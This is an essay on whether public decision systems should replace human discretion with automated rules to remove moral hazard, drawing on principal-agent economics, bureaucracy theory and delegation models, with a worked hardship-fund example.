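# Human Discretion or Automated Rules: Should Decision Systems Try to Remove Moral Hazard?

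## What moral hazard is and what removing it would mean

Moral hazard is the risk that someone acting for others serves their own ends because nobody can fully observe their conduct. It can arise when public bodies, courts and companies leave many decisions about people to individual officials, judges and managers, since those who rely on the decisions seldom see how the decision-makers reached them. One response is to supervise the decision-makers more closely. Another, which computers have made easier, is to give the decisions to a fixed rule, a score or an AI system.

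In a hypothetical case, a city council sets up a small fund for residents who face an urgent bill they cannot pay. One officer reads the applications, talks to the claimants and can refuse a claim or pay up to 1,000 euros. At the end of the year, the council receives a list of payments and refusals, with a line of explanation beside each. In January, the officer refuses a man whose heating has broken down. She may have been too lazy to read past the first page of his file. She may dislike people from his part of town. Another claimant may have bribed her for the money. Or she may have given the last of the month's budget, out of kindness, to a mother who wept in her office but did not strictly qualify. The refusal would look the same on the council's list in all four cases.

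In economics, the council is the principal, the party on whose behalf someone decides, and the officer is the agent, the party who decides. The man with the broken heating is the decision subject, the person about whom she decides. The officer has discretion, meaning authority to choose among several permitted decisions by her own judgement of the case. Lawyers tend to picture discretion as a space. Davis (2022), in *Prosecutorial discretion in international criminal justice*, collects several versions of this picture, the best known being the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's hole in a doughnut, an open area surrounded by restrictions. Davis rejects the picture because social forces outside the law steer decisions as surely as rules do, and prefers to define discretion as the act of reaching a reasoned decision. The objection is fair, but a rule-maker can do little except widen or narrow the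 hole, so the doughnut is more useful when asking whether to remove discretion.

### Conduct, motive and error

Moral hazard in the strict sense concerns hidden actions. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) traces the problem to an asymmetry of information. The principal cannot observe the agent's action and so cannot write a contract about it. In the model, the agent takes an action *a*, and the outcome *x* depends on both *a* and chance. The principal sees only *x*, so the contract can reward only results, even though a bad result may reflect bad work or bad luck.

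Holmstrom's worked example is a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner can observe effort, the best contract pays a flat wage of ¼ and the repairman supplies an effort of 1. If the owner can observe only the running time, the best contract ties pay to it, and the repairman carries a risk he would rather avoid. His effort falls to ½, which halves the machine's expected life. Economists do not mean "effort" literally, as Holmstrom (2018) points out in his Nobel lecture. For the hardship officer, it covers reading the file, telephoning the landlord and turning down the bribe, all of which a sufficiently patient observer could see.

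A hidden motive is harder to catch. Suppose the officer pays a claimant the 400 euros he ought to receive, but does so because he is her cousin. A camera above her desk would record nothing wrong. Administrative law calls this an abuse of discretion. *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"* distinguishes abusing discretion, which is making a permissible choice for an illegitimate reason, from exceeding it, which is choosing something the law forbids. The article treats abuse as in one sense the lesser wrong, since the same choice made for a good reason would have satisfied the lawmakers. That is persuasive for a single payment, but less so over a year, because an officer who favours her cousins will probably judge them deserving more often than they are.

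The officer can also make an honest error. She might read every page, want to do right by the man, and still misjudge how cold his flat is. Or she might pay one household 300 euros in the morning and another in the same position 500 euros in the afternoon. She is not acting in her own interest in either case, and a bonus or a threat is unlikely to improve her judgement much.

Writers on discretion often treat these problems as one, and the history of Dutch student grants shows why they should be distinguished. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials once set each grant by their own view of the student. The head of the department might see an applicant arrive by car and conclude that he could pay for his own education. A girl could receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. This was prejudice, but probably not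 moral hazard. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) attributes the lower grants for women to the organisation's informal code, so the officials who applied it were hiding nothing from their superiors. A fixed rule that ignored sewing would have ended the injustice, but this would not have shown that any official had been self-serving.

Suppose the council replaces the officer's judgement with a table that grants 450 euros to anyone with a broken heater, two children and an income under 1,200 euros a month. The man then receives 450 euros whether she despises him or pities him. Doubts about a person's motives matter in practice only while that person has a choice to make, so removing the choice looks like a cure, and nobody has to find out what the officer is really like. But her motives still matter if the table leaves her anything else to decide, such as what income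 to enter, whether the heater counts as broken, or whether to delay the file.

### Narrowing, watching, replacing

The hardship officer's real counterparts are what the American political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats. These are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work. Lipsky introduced the idea in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and developed it in a book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). In his view, these employees' separate decisions add up to the policy that citizens actually receive. He thought their discretion would persist because many of their situations are too complicated for written instructions, and because the public wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality.

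Lipsky blames these workers' failings more on workload than on selfishness. They have too many clients and too little time, so they invent shortcuts, which turn into habits and then into favouritism or stereotyping. If the hardship officer skipped the second page because ninety other files were waiting, the council has a staffing problem that it could easily mistake for moral hazard.

A principal who suspects the agent can narrow the agent's options by rule. The council might cap payments at 500 euros, or fix a range for each kind of bill. The agent then has bounded discretion, the freedom to choose within limits set in advance. Lipsky's book gives many examples of officials evading such limits. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a rule meant to end staff discretion over who lived where. Applicants would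 receive offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused would go back to the bottom of the list. Staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly white applicants told them how to have their cases treated as emergencies, stretched the provisions for exceptions, and mislaid other people's files. In New York, a law imposing mandatory life sentences on drug dealers also applied to addicts who had sold an occasional dose of methadone, and the district attorney, Richard Kuh, began charging them with lesser crimes than they had committed. Officials in both cities got around the rules in much the same way, out of racial favouritism in Boston and mercy in New York, and a tighter rule would have stopped both.

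The council could instead leave the officer her choices and monitor how she makes them. Holmstrom calls monitoring the "natural remedy", and his main result is that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both principal and agent better off. Machine evaluation, in which software scores people, conduct or cases in place of a human assessor, makes such information easier to collect. But Holmstrom assumes an outcome that both sides can see and value, like the running time of a machine. The hardship fund has no such outcome, since nobody records whether the money went to the household that needed it most. Lipsky argues that public services in general have a similar problem. An agency can hold its staff to account only if it knows what it wants from them and can measure it, and for work of this kind it usually can do neither.

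Staff also produce much of the information their managers use to judge them. Police in Washington, D.C., took pride in a fall in serious crime until a study found that they were reporting most burglaries as involving goods worth less than fifty dollars, the threshold for a felony. Whoever designs the score also decides which faults count. Under President Nixon, the federal welfare department audited only the cases that local offices had accepted, so welfare workers had a reason to avoid wrongly accepting applicants but no matching reason to avoid wrongly rejecting them.

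The most thorough remedy is to replace the agent with an automated rule, meaning a procedure, written by hand or learned from data, that produces a decision without a person judging the case. Lipsky argued in 1980 that street-level work calls for judgement "for which machines cannot substitute". That is outdated as a claim about what software can do, but his worry went beyond capability. He accepted that computers could sort people into categories and even advise them, and predicted that the rich would keep paying for human teachers and doctors while the poor made do with terminals.

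Many systems are only partly automated, with software that recommends a decision and an official who may decide otherwise. This power to override the software restores discretion, at least formally. By the early 1980s, Dutch grant officers were formally responsible for every award but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Partial automation can also work poorly. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily.

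### Where the discretion goes

Bovens and Zouridis describe such a replacement in three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials mostly type case data into a system that works out the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases, and people only build and manage the system, answer questions and deal with objections.

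Dutch speeding fines moved quickly from human discretion to automated rules. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. Afterwards a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computers issued a fixed fine. Drivers could no longer have a fine reduced by proving that a traffic sign was missing. The approach has since spread. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settle about 90 per cent of the 11 million income tax returns that citizens file each year.

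Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge that this removes the personal preferences of the official handling the file and brings administration close to the ideal of impersonal rule-following that the sociologist Max Weber described. But they argue that discretion has moved to the people who turned the statute into decision trees, settled what its vague terms mean, and chose which databases to connect. They see these designers (here, anyone who writes the rule, chooses the data or sets the target of an automated system) as the new street-level bureaucrats, although they never meet a claimant. Designers can also get the law wrong. A Dutch administrative court rejected the interpretation of the provisions on travel expenses built into the student grant system.

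The council that automates its hardship fund will therefore hire a designer, who is also an agent. Suppose he defines an urgent bill as one due within fourteen days. He may have thought hard about this definition, or he may have picked it because it was easy to code or would please the finance department. The man with the broken heating cannot bribe the designer or give him a chance to dislike his face, which is a real gain. But the designer's lapse affects every claimant at once, while the officer's affected one. Automated rules can also be hard to inspect, although a written rule ought to be easier to inspect than a state of mind. Zouridis and colleagues found the content of the decision rules in the child benefit and tax systems virtually untraceable. The software had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not isolate the rules from the process around them.

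Their chapter also qualifies the original account. It reports a 2007 study by Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, who found that staff in system-level bureaucracies kept some freedom of interpretation, so automation had hidden their discretion without shifting it. Ministers and senior managers still hold formal authority over what the engineers build. The original account is also limited to large agencies that process standard cases by the thousand, and does not extend to schools, courts or social work.

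The decision subject can also be a source of moral hazard. In insurance, a standard example, the insurer cannot see how carefully a customer drives, and Holmstrom shows that the best policy then leaves the customer to bear part of any loss. Similarly, a resident who knows about the hardship fund may save less for a broken heater or misreport his income. An officer who visits his flat might notice, but an online form cannot detect this unless someone connects it to tax records, as the Dutch agencies have done. So the council has reason to doubt the conduct of the official, the claimant and the designer, and a measure that restrains one of them may give another more freedom to act badly. The officials include senior managers. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* criticises Lipsky for setting managers' discretion aside, and argues from a qualitative study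 that they too can exercise a good deal of it.

### A sound aim, or one cost among others?

The proposal to remove moral hazard has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a decision system is better the less room it leaves anyone to act on hidden motives, and its designers should bring that room as close to zero as possible. On the weak reading, moral hazard is a problem like delay or error, worth reducing as long as the reduction does more good than harm. The economics behind the term supports the weak reading. Holmstrom's contracts allow for some loss from hidden action because full observation is generally "either impossible or prohibitively costly", and economists have since modelled when a principal does better to fix the decision in advance.

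Taken literally, the strong reading would also justify closing the council's hardship fund, because that would remove all moral hazard from it. American welfare departments did something close to this in the late 1960s. When the welfare rights movement pressed caseworkers to make discretionary grants to large numbers of recipients, departments across the country abolished the special grants for furniture and other items. This prevented caseworkers from misusing the grants, but it also meant that families could no longer receive them.

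Anyone who defends removal as an aim must therefore add that claimants should still get decisions, and tolerably good ones, which concedes that removing moral hazard has to be weighed against other aims. A defender can still hold that moral hazard deserves extra weight. Refusing the man with the broken heating out of spite wrongs him in a way that a threshold that happens to exclude him does not, and a city might reasonably accept somewhat worse decisions to be rid of spite. How much worse is partly a moral question and partly a factual one, which depends on how often officers like this one serve themselves, what claimants lose when nobody can consider a circumstance that the table omits, and whether designers behave any better than the officials they replace.

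## Writing on bureaucracy and mechanical rules

The idea of a decision that does not depend on who makes it is much older than the computer. The best-known description is Max Weber's, in the posthumous *Economy and Society* (1921). He wrote that a bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it keeps "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements" out of official business. He called this *sine ira et studio*, roughly "without anger or partiality". He compared such an organisation to a machine, and thought it was as clearly superior to older kinds of administration as machines are to handwork.

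The older officials Weber describes owed their posts to a ruler's favour and lived off them. A ruler could let a tax collector take his salary out of the receipts and hand over the rest, but this strongly tempted the collector to keep too much and usually disappointed the ruler. Alternatively, the collector could pay the ruler a fixed sum and keep whatever else he collected. In Holmstrom's terms, this second bargain makes the agent bear the results of his own effort, but it also gives him a reason to overtax people who have no say in the bargain. Modern bureaucracies instead pay a fixed salary, separate public money from the official's own, keep written files and let people appeal to a superior. So Weber's official stays honest largely because of how the state pays and supervises him, and only partly because of the rules he applies.

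Weber did not think impersonal administration required officials to stop using judgement. Lawyers of his day angrily rejected the picture of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops a verdict out at the bottom. He suspected they were angry because a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come rather close to it. But he also held that even officials with wide freedom needed reasons open to rational debate, whether they were applying a norm or weighing ends and means. By that standard, the hardship officer may decide as she thinks best if she has a reason that can be debated rationally. The standard is weak because she can pay her cousin for one reason and record another.

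### Weber's fear of the result

Weber disliked much of what he described. In *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"*, an excerpt from a 1909 debate in Vienna, he tells his fellow social reformers that rational calculation is turning every worker into a small cog who asks only how to become a bigger one. He thought nobody could stop this, so he was concerned with how to protect the rest of humanity from "this partitioning of the soul".

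*Economy and Society* adds the political worry that a bureaucracy, being impersonal, will work for anybody who gains control of it. An occupying army need only replace the top officials. Bismarck spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and was surprised when they carried on unconcerned after he resigned. Bureaucracies also have interests of their own. They keep more secrets than their work requires, and Weber thought that a bureaucracy's interest in its own power decided the matter when an appeal to "reasons of state" left the answer open. Impersonal rules can therefore restrain an official's private motives without restraining those of the organisation or the people who control it.

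*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) applies this worry to AI. It draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and that this variety allows some of them to question an instruction or blow the whistle. If AI systems take over much of the work, that variety may shrink, and the bureaucracy may be less able to resist an extreme policy, even a lawful one. Schmitz and Bryson still think governments can use AI legitimately if they preserve clear lines of human accountability.

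Weber did not advocate everything now called Weberian. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, says that his later readers were the ones who used the term for traditional bureaucracy. His machine-like office was an ideal type, a simplified model for comparison with real offices. The model helps to explain why impersonal administration appeals to people, but it is not evidence that any office has achieved it.

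### Rules as a refuge

*Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), by the American sociologist Robert Merton, examines how such an organisation affects the people inside it. Merton began by observing that general rules require officials to sort individual problems into categories and treat them accordingly. The organisation needs its staff to do this reliably, so it rewards them with pensions and promotion by seniority. Over time, the staff value the rules for their own sake and forget their purpose. They then cope badly with cases the rules were not written for.

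Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States, even though he had spent the expedition on an American-flagged ship and at a base called Little America.

A clerk who refuses Balchen because an exception might harm her career is serving her own interests, but a supervisor who checks the file against the rule will find nothing wrong. Strict rules can therefore hide one form of moral hazard while they suppress others. Automation removes the clerk's motive, since software has no career to protect. But a program that applied the five-year rule would also have refused Balchen, and the manager who could correct it might be as afraid of making an exception as the clerk was.

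Merton explains why officials cling to existing rules. The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), asks why experts accept such rules instead of relying on their own judgement. He concludes that they usually do so under pressure from outsiders who distrust them. His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railway companies, electric utilities and rival agencies disputed the Corps's figures, which pushed the government towards more uniform and explicit rules for calculating them. Victorian actuaries had enough standing to resist such pressure. When a parliamentary committee sought standard calculations to show whether a life insurer was sound, they insisted that only an experienced actuary could tell.

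Porter sees numbers as a way for officials to make decisions without seeming to decide. If he is right, an agency's move to a mechanical procedure shows that somebody distrusted it, but not that its staff had misbehaved or that its decisions improved afterwards. For example, a council that automates its hardship fund after a newspaper scandal may be protecting itself more than its claimants.

### Where power collects

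The French sociologist Michel Crozier doubted that rules could remove the power to act on hidden motives. If they could, the preceding points would not trouble a defender of automated rules very much. Crozier complained that the debate on bureaucracy since Weber was still largely about myths, and for *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) he closely studied two French organisations, a clerical agency in Paris and a state-owned industrial monopoly.

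Rules governed nearly everything in the monopoly's factories except the breakdown of machines. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they could largely decide how and when repairs happened, and everybody else depended on them. They kept up an appearance of following the rules. Crozier argues that no set of rules covers everything, and that whoever controls the remaining uncertainty gains power. At the clerical agency, managers responded to each rush of work by enforcing the rules more strictly, which lowered morale further, a pattern he called a vicious circle.

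*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) applies the theory to software. Its most telling case is a system for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles that Virginia Eubanks had investigated. Applicants answered a standard survey, one algorithm ranked them by need, and another matched them with vacant flats. The workers who conducted the survey had no formal say in who was housed. But Eubanks found that agencies recorded answers differently, and that workers judged the same applicant differently depending on the applicant's attitude and their own ideas of how the system should work.

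Decision subjects can also find room to act. On platforms that pay people for small online tasks, software accepts or rejects the work, and in practice nobody can overrule it. Workers ask each other through back channels what it will accept. Pääkkönen and colleagues conclude that automation redistributes discretion rather than eliminating it. They suggest, as an untested idea, that systems should record who entered each piece of data so that analysts can look for differences between staff. This seems sensible and is close to the monitoring that Holmstrom recommends.

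Part of their argument applies only to handwritten rules and to models trained to classify cases, which can be retrained later but cannot reflect on a new circumstance when deciding a case. A current language model can consider a circumstance that nobody listed in advance. It still depends on the information people give it about the claimant, so the problem in Los Angeles would remain.

Case studies like these can show step by step how a rule fails and who gains from the failure, but not how often rules fail. Crozier studied two organisations, and Pääkkönen and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate their point. Merton's and Porter's examples are not a random sample either, and sociologists are less likely to study an office where a rule worked well for thirty years. The studies also seldom measure how much discretion survives, so even if discretion has moved, there may now be less of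 it. A survey worker who can slant an answer may do much less damage than a caseworker who could once refuse an applicant outright.

### Thick rules, thin rules and judgement

The historian Lorraine Daston shows in *Rules: A Short History of What We Live By* (2022) that, unlike the rules discussed so far, many rules for most of Western history required judgement. These rules, which she calls thick, come with examples, exceptions and advice, and whoever applies them is expected to adjust them to the case. A thin rule is meant to work without interpretation.

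The sixth-century Rule of St Benedict, written for monasteries, is one of her thick rules. It sets a daily measure of wine for each monk but lets the superior allow more if the work is hard or the summer is hot. The council's table of payments is a thin rule. A thick version might keep 450 euros as the usual sum, describe a few past cases, and warn the officer about claimants who have just lost their income.

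Daston does not regard thin rules as inferior. She thinks they work well where conditions are stable enough for the next case to resemble the last, and states and engineers have worked hard to create such conditions in parts of the world. Her explanation for why people now distrust discretion is that the word once meant both the ability to see which differences between cases matter and the authority to act on them. When people lost confidence in the ability, the authority seemed arbitrary.

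A trained model can take in far more detail than a table. But an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that training a model for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. The model may not indicate when a situation is rare. A claimant with unusual circumstances could fare badly under either system, but with the table he could at least see why.

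The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected to mechanical judgement even where it performs well. At MIT in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought it was the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he separates deciding, which a program can do by computation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum replies that we ought not to give computers some tasks, whether or not computers can do them, because a judge's understanding of people comes from living a human life.

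This is a moral claim, so better software does not refute it. But the claim does not show that human judges use their understanding well, which anyone worried about moral hazard will question. Weizenbaum's book also warns that people can use computers to deceive. When President Nixon's administration bombed Cambodia in secret, the people who controlled the Pentagon's computers had a motive to deceive, and they had the machines turn true reports of the air strikes into false ones. Government leaders believed the false reports partly because they came from a computer.

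### Gaming against corruption

An online debate about *Dune*, Frank Herbert's novel of a society that bans thinking machines, sets two of these dangers against each other. The essay that began it considers why anyone would forbid even a pocket calculator. It argues that a simple decider, whether a clerk with a checklist or a program, needs signals that are easy to read, such as a degree or a test score. People then try to improve the signal itself until it no longer indicates what it used to, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. If an employer gives every programmer the same test, the results soon show only who has looked up the answer, whereas a human interviewer can think of a new question. The essay would allow automation only where the signal is nearly the same as the thing wanted, or where mistakes do little harm, as with a minimum height for a fairground ride.

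One commenter replied that this was a complaint about bureaucracy, and that there are not enough competent people to do without it. A capable person who manages many less capable ones by giving them guidelines has created a bureaucracy again. The commenter was more worried about corruption. People with more leeway have more room to abuse it, and a corrupt government endangers a country more than a slightly inefficient one, which is why constitutions bind officials with written rules.

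The essayist answered by citing James Madison, who warned in *The Federalist* No. 48 (1788) against relying on "parchment barriers". On this view, written limits do not restrain power by themselves, and the separation of powers works because it gives other people the means and the motive to resist.

Madison gives a good answer to the claim that only rules can prevent corruption, but his remedy is to add more officials, so it offers little support for relying on one wise official. The hardship fund would need a second officer to review refusals and perhaps an appeal panel, which could easily cost more than the fund pays out. The reviewers might also defer to the first officer or collude with her. The essay also overestimates human deciders, who, like rules, can respond to signals that are easy to produce. The mother who wept in the officer's office may have been desperate, or may have heard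 that weeping helped. The debate includes no figures for how much gaming or corruption either arrangement produces.

### Automating a policy and optimising it

So far, people have written the rules and software has at most applied them. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, consider software that also looks for the rules. They see government AI as the latest stage of the rationalization that Weber described. They distinguish automating a policy, where software carries out a rule, for example by calculating a tax return, from optimising a policy, where people set only the goal and software works out which rules will best achieve it.

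Mökander and Schroeder illustrate optimisation with a thought experiment. A country agrees that its taxes should reduce economic inequality as far as possible. Policymakers turn this aim into a formula, perhaps one that combines measures of income and wealth inequality. They choose what the system may change, such as tax rates, exemptions and credits, and give it detailed data on what people earn, own and do. The system then uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It tries different taxes on the population, observes how people respond, and keeps revising the policy. Parts of this already exist in research. Mökander and Schroeder cite *The AI Economist* (2022), in which Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained simulated taxpayers and a simulated government together and found tax policies that produced higher social welfare than standard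 ones.

Tax officials in this imaginary country have no discretion, and the system does exactly what its designers intended, but Mökander and Schroeder still find problems with it. The single goal crowds out other values, such as individual freedom. Citizens may regard tax as something they owe one another, but the system treats them as experimental subjects. It also learns to shape their preferences, and so influences the ends they were supposed to choose for themselves. The usual calls for fair, transparent and accountable AI do not help much here, because the problems do not come from a malfunction.

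Optimisation also gives more power to whoever writes the goal. Suppose the council told its software to distribute the hardship fund in whatever way minimised complaints. The software might learn to pay only people who complain, although nobody had written such a rule or would have defended one. Mökander and Schroeder see an advantage here, because a government that has to state its goal precisely exposes it to public argument, whereas a caseworker's priorities may never come to light. This is a benefit as long as the government publishes the goal that the software actually pursues.

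Their comparison of the Swedish and American tax systems shows both the appeal and a limit of consistent rules. They cite research by Sven Steinmo and John D'Attoma, who found that people tend to obey laws and trust institutions more where rules are clear and applied consistently. Sweden's tax system has few special deductions, and most people can file a return with a tap on their phone. Americans dislike paying tax partly because they suspect that others get a better deal from the many exemptions. But lawmakers wrote those exemptions, sometimes to please their supporters, and tax officials have no discretion over them, so software would apply them too.

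Mökander and Schroeder accept that automation makes people less dependent on the arbitrary will of officials, and they consider this a good reason to support it. But they argue that uneven enforcement has so far softened the effect of laws, and suggest that if the state applied every law exactly, people might discover they had never been comfortable with some of them. The New York prosecutor who undercharged addicts for selling methadone softened the law in this way. Such leniency protected only defendants whose prosecutor was inclined to mercy, and it may have let legislators put off changing a law that few of them would have wanted fully enforced.

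## Economic models of when to take discretion away

Economists use delegation models to compare the harm done by rigid rules with the harm done by self-serving officials. Writers on bureaucracy describe both harms but seldom compare them. In these models, a principal needs a decision that depends on facts only the agent knows. The principal cannot tie the agent's pay to the decision, so can only choose which decisions to allow. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces the approach to Bengt Holmstrom's 1978 doctoral thesis and a chapter he published in 1984.

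### A cap on the officer's payments

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates Holmstrom's main example, which fits the hardship fund well. The right decision in each case is a number θ (theta), which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The fund pays up to 1,000 euros, so θ = 0.6 means a claimant should receive 600 euros. The officer sees θ and the council does not. She wants to pay θ + b, where b is her bias. If b = 0.2, she wants to give every claimant 200 euros too much, perhaps because she enjoys being thanked. The council's loss is the square of the difference between the payment and θ, so an error of 200 euros causes four times the loss of an error of 100.

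If the council pays everyone the same amount, the best amount is 500 euros, the average of what claimants ought to receive. The officer's motives then can't affect the payment, but it also can't be adjusted for differences between claimants. The average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the council instead lets the officer pay what she likes, she overpays by b every time and the loss is b². When b = 0.2, the loss is 0.040, less than half the loss from the fixed payment. When b = 0.4, it is 0.160, almost twice the loss from the fixed payment. The two losses are equal when b is about 0.29.

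Holmstrom's solution is to let the officer choose freely up to a cap. The best cap is 1 − b, or 800 euros when b = 0.2. A claimant who ought to receive less than 600 euros then gets 200 too much, and the loss is b² as before. Claimants who ought to receive between 600 and 1,000 euros all get 800, which is right on average. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general condition that the best cap is the payment the principal would choose knowing only that the cap binds.

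The cap binds for a share 2b of claimants. Their right payments cover a range of width 2b, which has a variance of b²/3. The average loss is therefore

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³, for b up to 1/2.

With b = 0.2, the loss under a cap is 0.029, compared with 0.040 under full discretion. With b = 0.4, the loss under a cap is 0.075. A council that compared only full discretion (0.160) with a fixed payment (0.083) would take the decision away from this second officer, although capping her payments would give a smaller loss. The gain over a fixed payment is small because the cap of 600 euros binds for four claimants in five, so her knowledge helps only with the remaining fifth. At b = 0.5, the cap falls to 500 euros and the officer always pays exactly that, so the cap is identical to a fixed payment. In this model, then, a fixed payment is best only if the officer's bias is at least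 half the range of payments.

Later work shows that the cap does not depend on these exact assumptions. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) describe the best set of permitted decisions for a much wider class of problems and apply the theory to regulating a monopolist. They find that a single unbroken range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Their earlier *Relational delegation* (2007) finds that when the bias is small, a simple upper limit is best for any smooth distribution of cases.

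### Adding a machine

A single fixed payment is a crude automated rule. Suppose the council instead buys a model that predicts the right payment from the application form and explains 70 per cent of the variance. The loss is then the unexplained 30 per cent of 1/12, or 0.025. The model does better than an officer with full discretion if her bias b is above 0.16, and better than an officer under the best cap if b is above 0.18. At b = 0.2 the model is slightly better than the capped officer, and at b = 0.4 it is far better.

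The council can also combine the machine with the officer. Suppose the machine reports only whether the right payment is above or below 371 euros, which would explain 70 per cent of the variance. When it reports "below", the remaining range is so narrow that an officer with b = 0.2 would do more harm than good, so the council pays a flat 185 euros. When it reports "above", the council lets her choose any payment up to 800 euros. The average loss falls to 0.019, lower than with either the machine or the capped officer alone.

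| Arrangement | Loss at b = 0.2 | Loss at b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment for everyone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Discretion up to the best cap | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Machine alone | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Machine, with capped discretion where it helps | 0.019 | 0.025 |

For the officer with b = 0.4, the last two rows are equal because the council should give her no discretion in either group. More generally, an officer should have some discretion only if her bias is less than half the width of the range the machine leaves open. If a better machine could place every claim within a range of 100 euros, the council should let her adjust the payment only if her bias were below 50 euros. The case for discretion thus depends on how much the officer knows beyond what the machine can predict, and better machines can reduce that amount.

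Real teams may do worse than the last row of the table. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a person who hands over a category of cases whenever the machine performs better on it, but also notes that people tend to prefer keeping control of decisions and may be biased towards or against algorithms.

### When a simple cap is not the best limit

The council needs to know roughly how claims are distributed before it can set a good cap, and even the best cap can do worse than a short menu of payments. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to the hardship fund. Half the claimants should receive 400 euros and half 900, and the officer wants to pay each of them 100 too much. The best cap is 900 euros. It stops her from overpaying the second group, but she still pays the first group 500, for an average loss of 0.005 (squared error, in thousands of euros). If the council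 instead allows only payments of 400 and 900, she always chooses the right one, because 400 is closer than 900 to the 500 she would like to pay the first group. The menu removes the entire loss, although she is just as biased and still makes every decision.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, consider a principal who does not know how cases are distributed and wants to limit the worst-case loss. Among fixed sets of permitted decisions, including caps, full discretion is best for b up to 1/2, and no discretion is best above that. The principal can do better by choosing the limits partly at random. With b = 0.4, the officer could always pay about 355 euros, could never pay between 355 and about 445, and could sometimes choose from a higher range whose limits the council draws by lot. This lowers the worst-case loss from 0.160 to 0.126. The gap discourages her from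 adding a little to every small payment, while the higher range lets her make a large one when the need is great. Claimants might accept the gap, but they would probably object to a lottery over how much the officer may pay them.

The council may also not know how biased each officer is. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* considers whether to let officers choose between different degrees of freedom, so that their choices reveal their preferences. If the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that large errors are much worse than small ones, the best policy is to give every officer the same cap.

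These models all assume that the officer already knows the facts. Ball and Gao instead assume that she has to work to find them out, and that the council cannot see how hard she works. Discretion then gives her a reason to read the file, because she can act on what she learns. The council can encourage her further by forbidding the payment she would choose if she had learned nothing. If she is slightly biased, the council loses little from this ban, because it would not have chosen that payment itself without more information. If she shares its preferences exactly, the ban removes the payment that the council would want too. Under some assumptions about the cost of effort, the council therefore does better with a slightly biased officer than with an unbiased one, provided it designs the set of permitted payments carefully.

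### Rewarding what can be measured

The council could score the officer's choices and reward her for good ones, instead of limiting what she can choose. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how this can go wrong when a job has several parts. They start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the tests covered.

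The article's formal example is a builder who renovates a house. He divides his hours between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care over details, which she cannot. He finds both equally tiring and is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. The house is worthless to her if he takes no care. On a fixed wage, he works those hours and is willing to divide them as she wishes, because he does not mind how they are split. If she offers even a small bonus for punctuality, he spends all his time on speed because it pays more than care. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even though she can measure punctuality and even if he does not mind risk.

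The result is this extreme because the builder can switch freely between the tasks and because care is essential. Under milder assumptions, the same problem reduces the best bonus but does not always eliminate it. An officer scored by software on cases closed per day would face the same temptation as the builder, because closed cases are easy to count but the quality of the officer's judgment is hard to measure.

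In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom gives cases where people went further and manipulated the measure itself. Under pressure from sales targets, branch managers at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers did not know about. The accounts brought in about 2.6 million dollars in profit, and the bank paid 185 million dollars in penalties. In Atlanta, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, where teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

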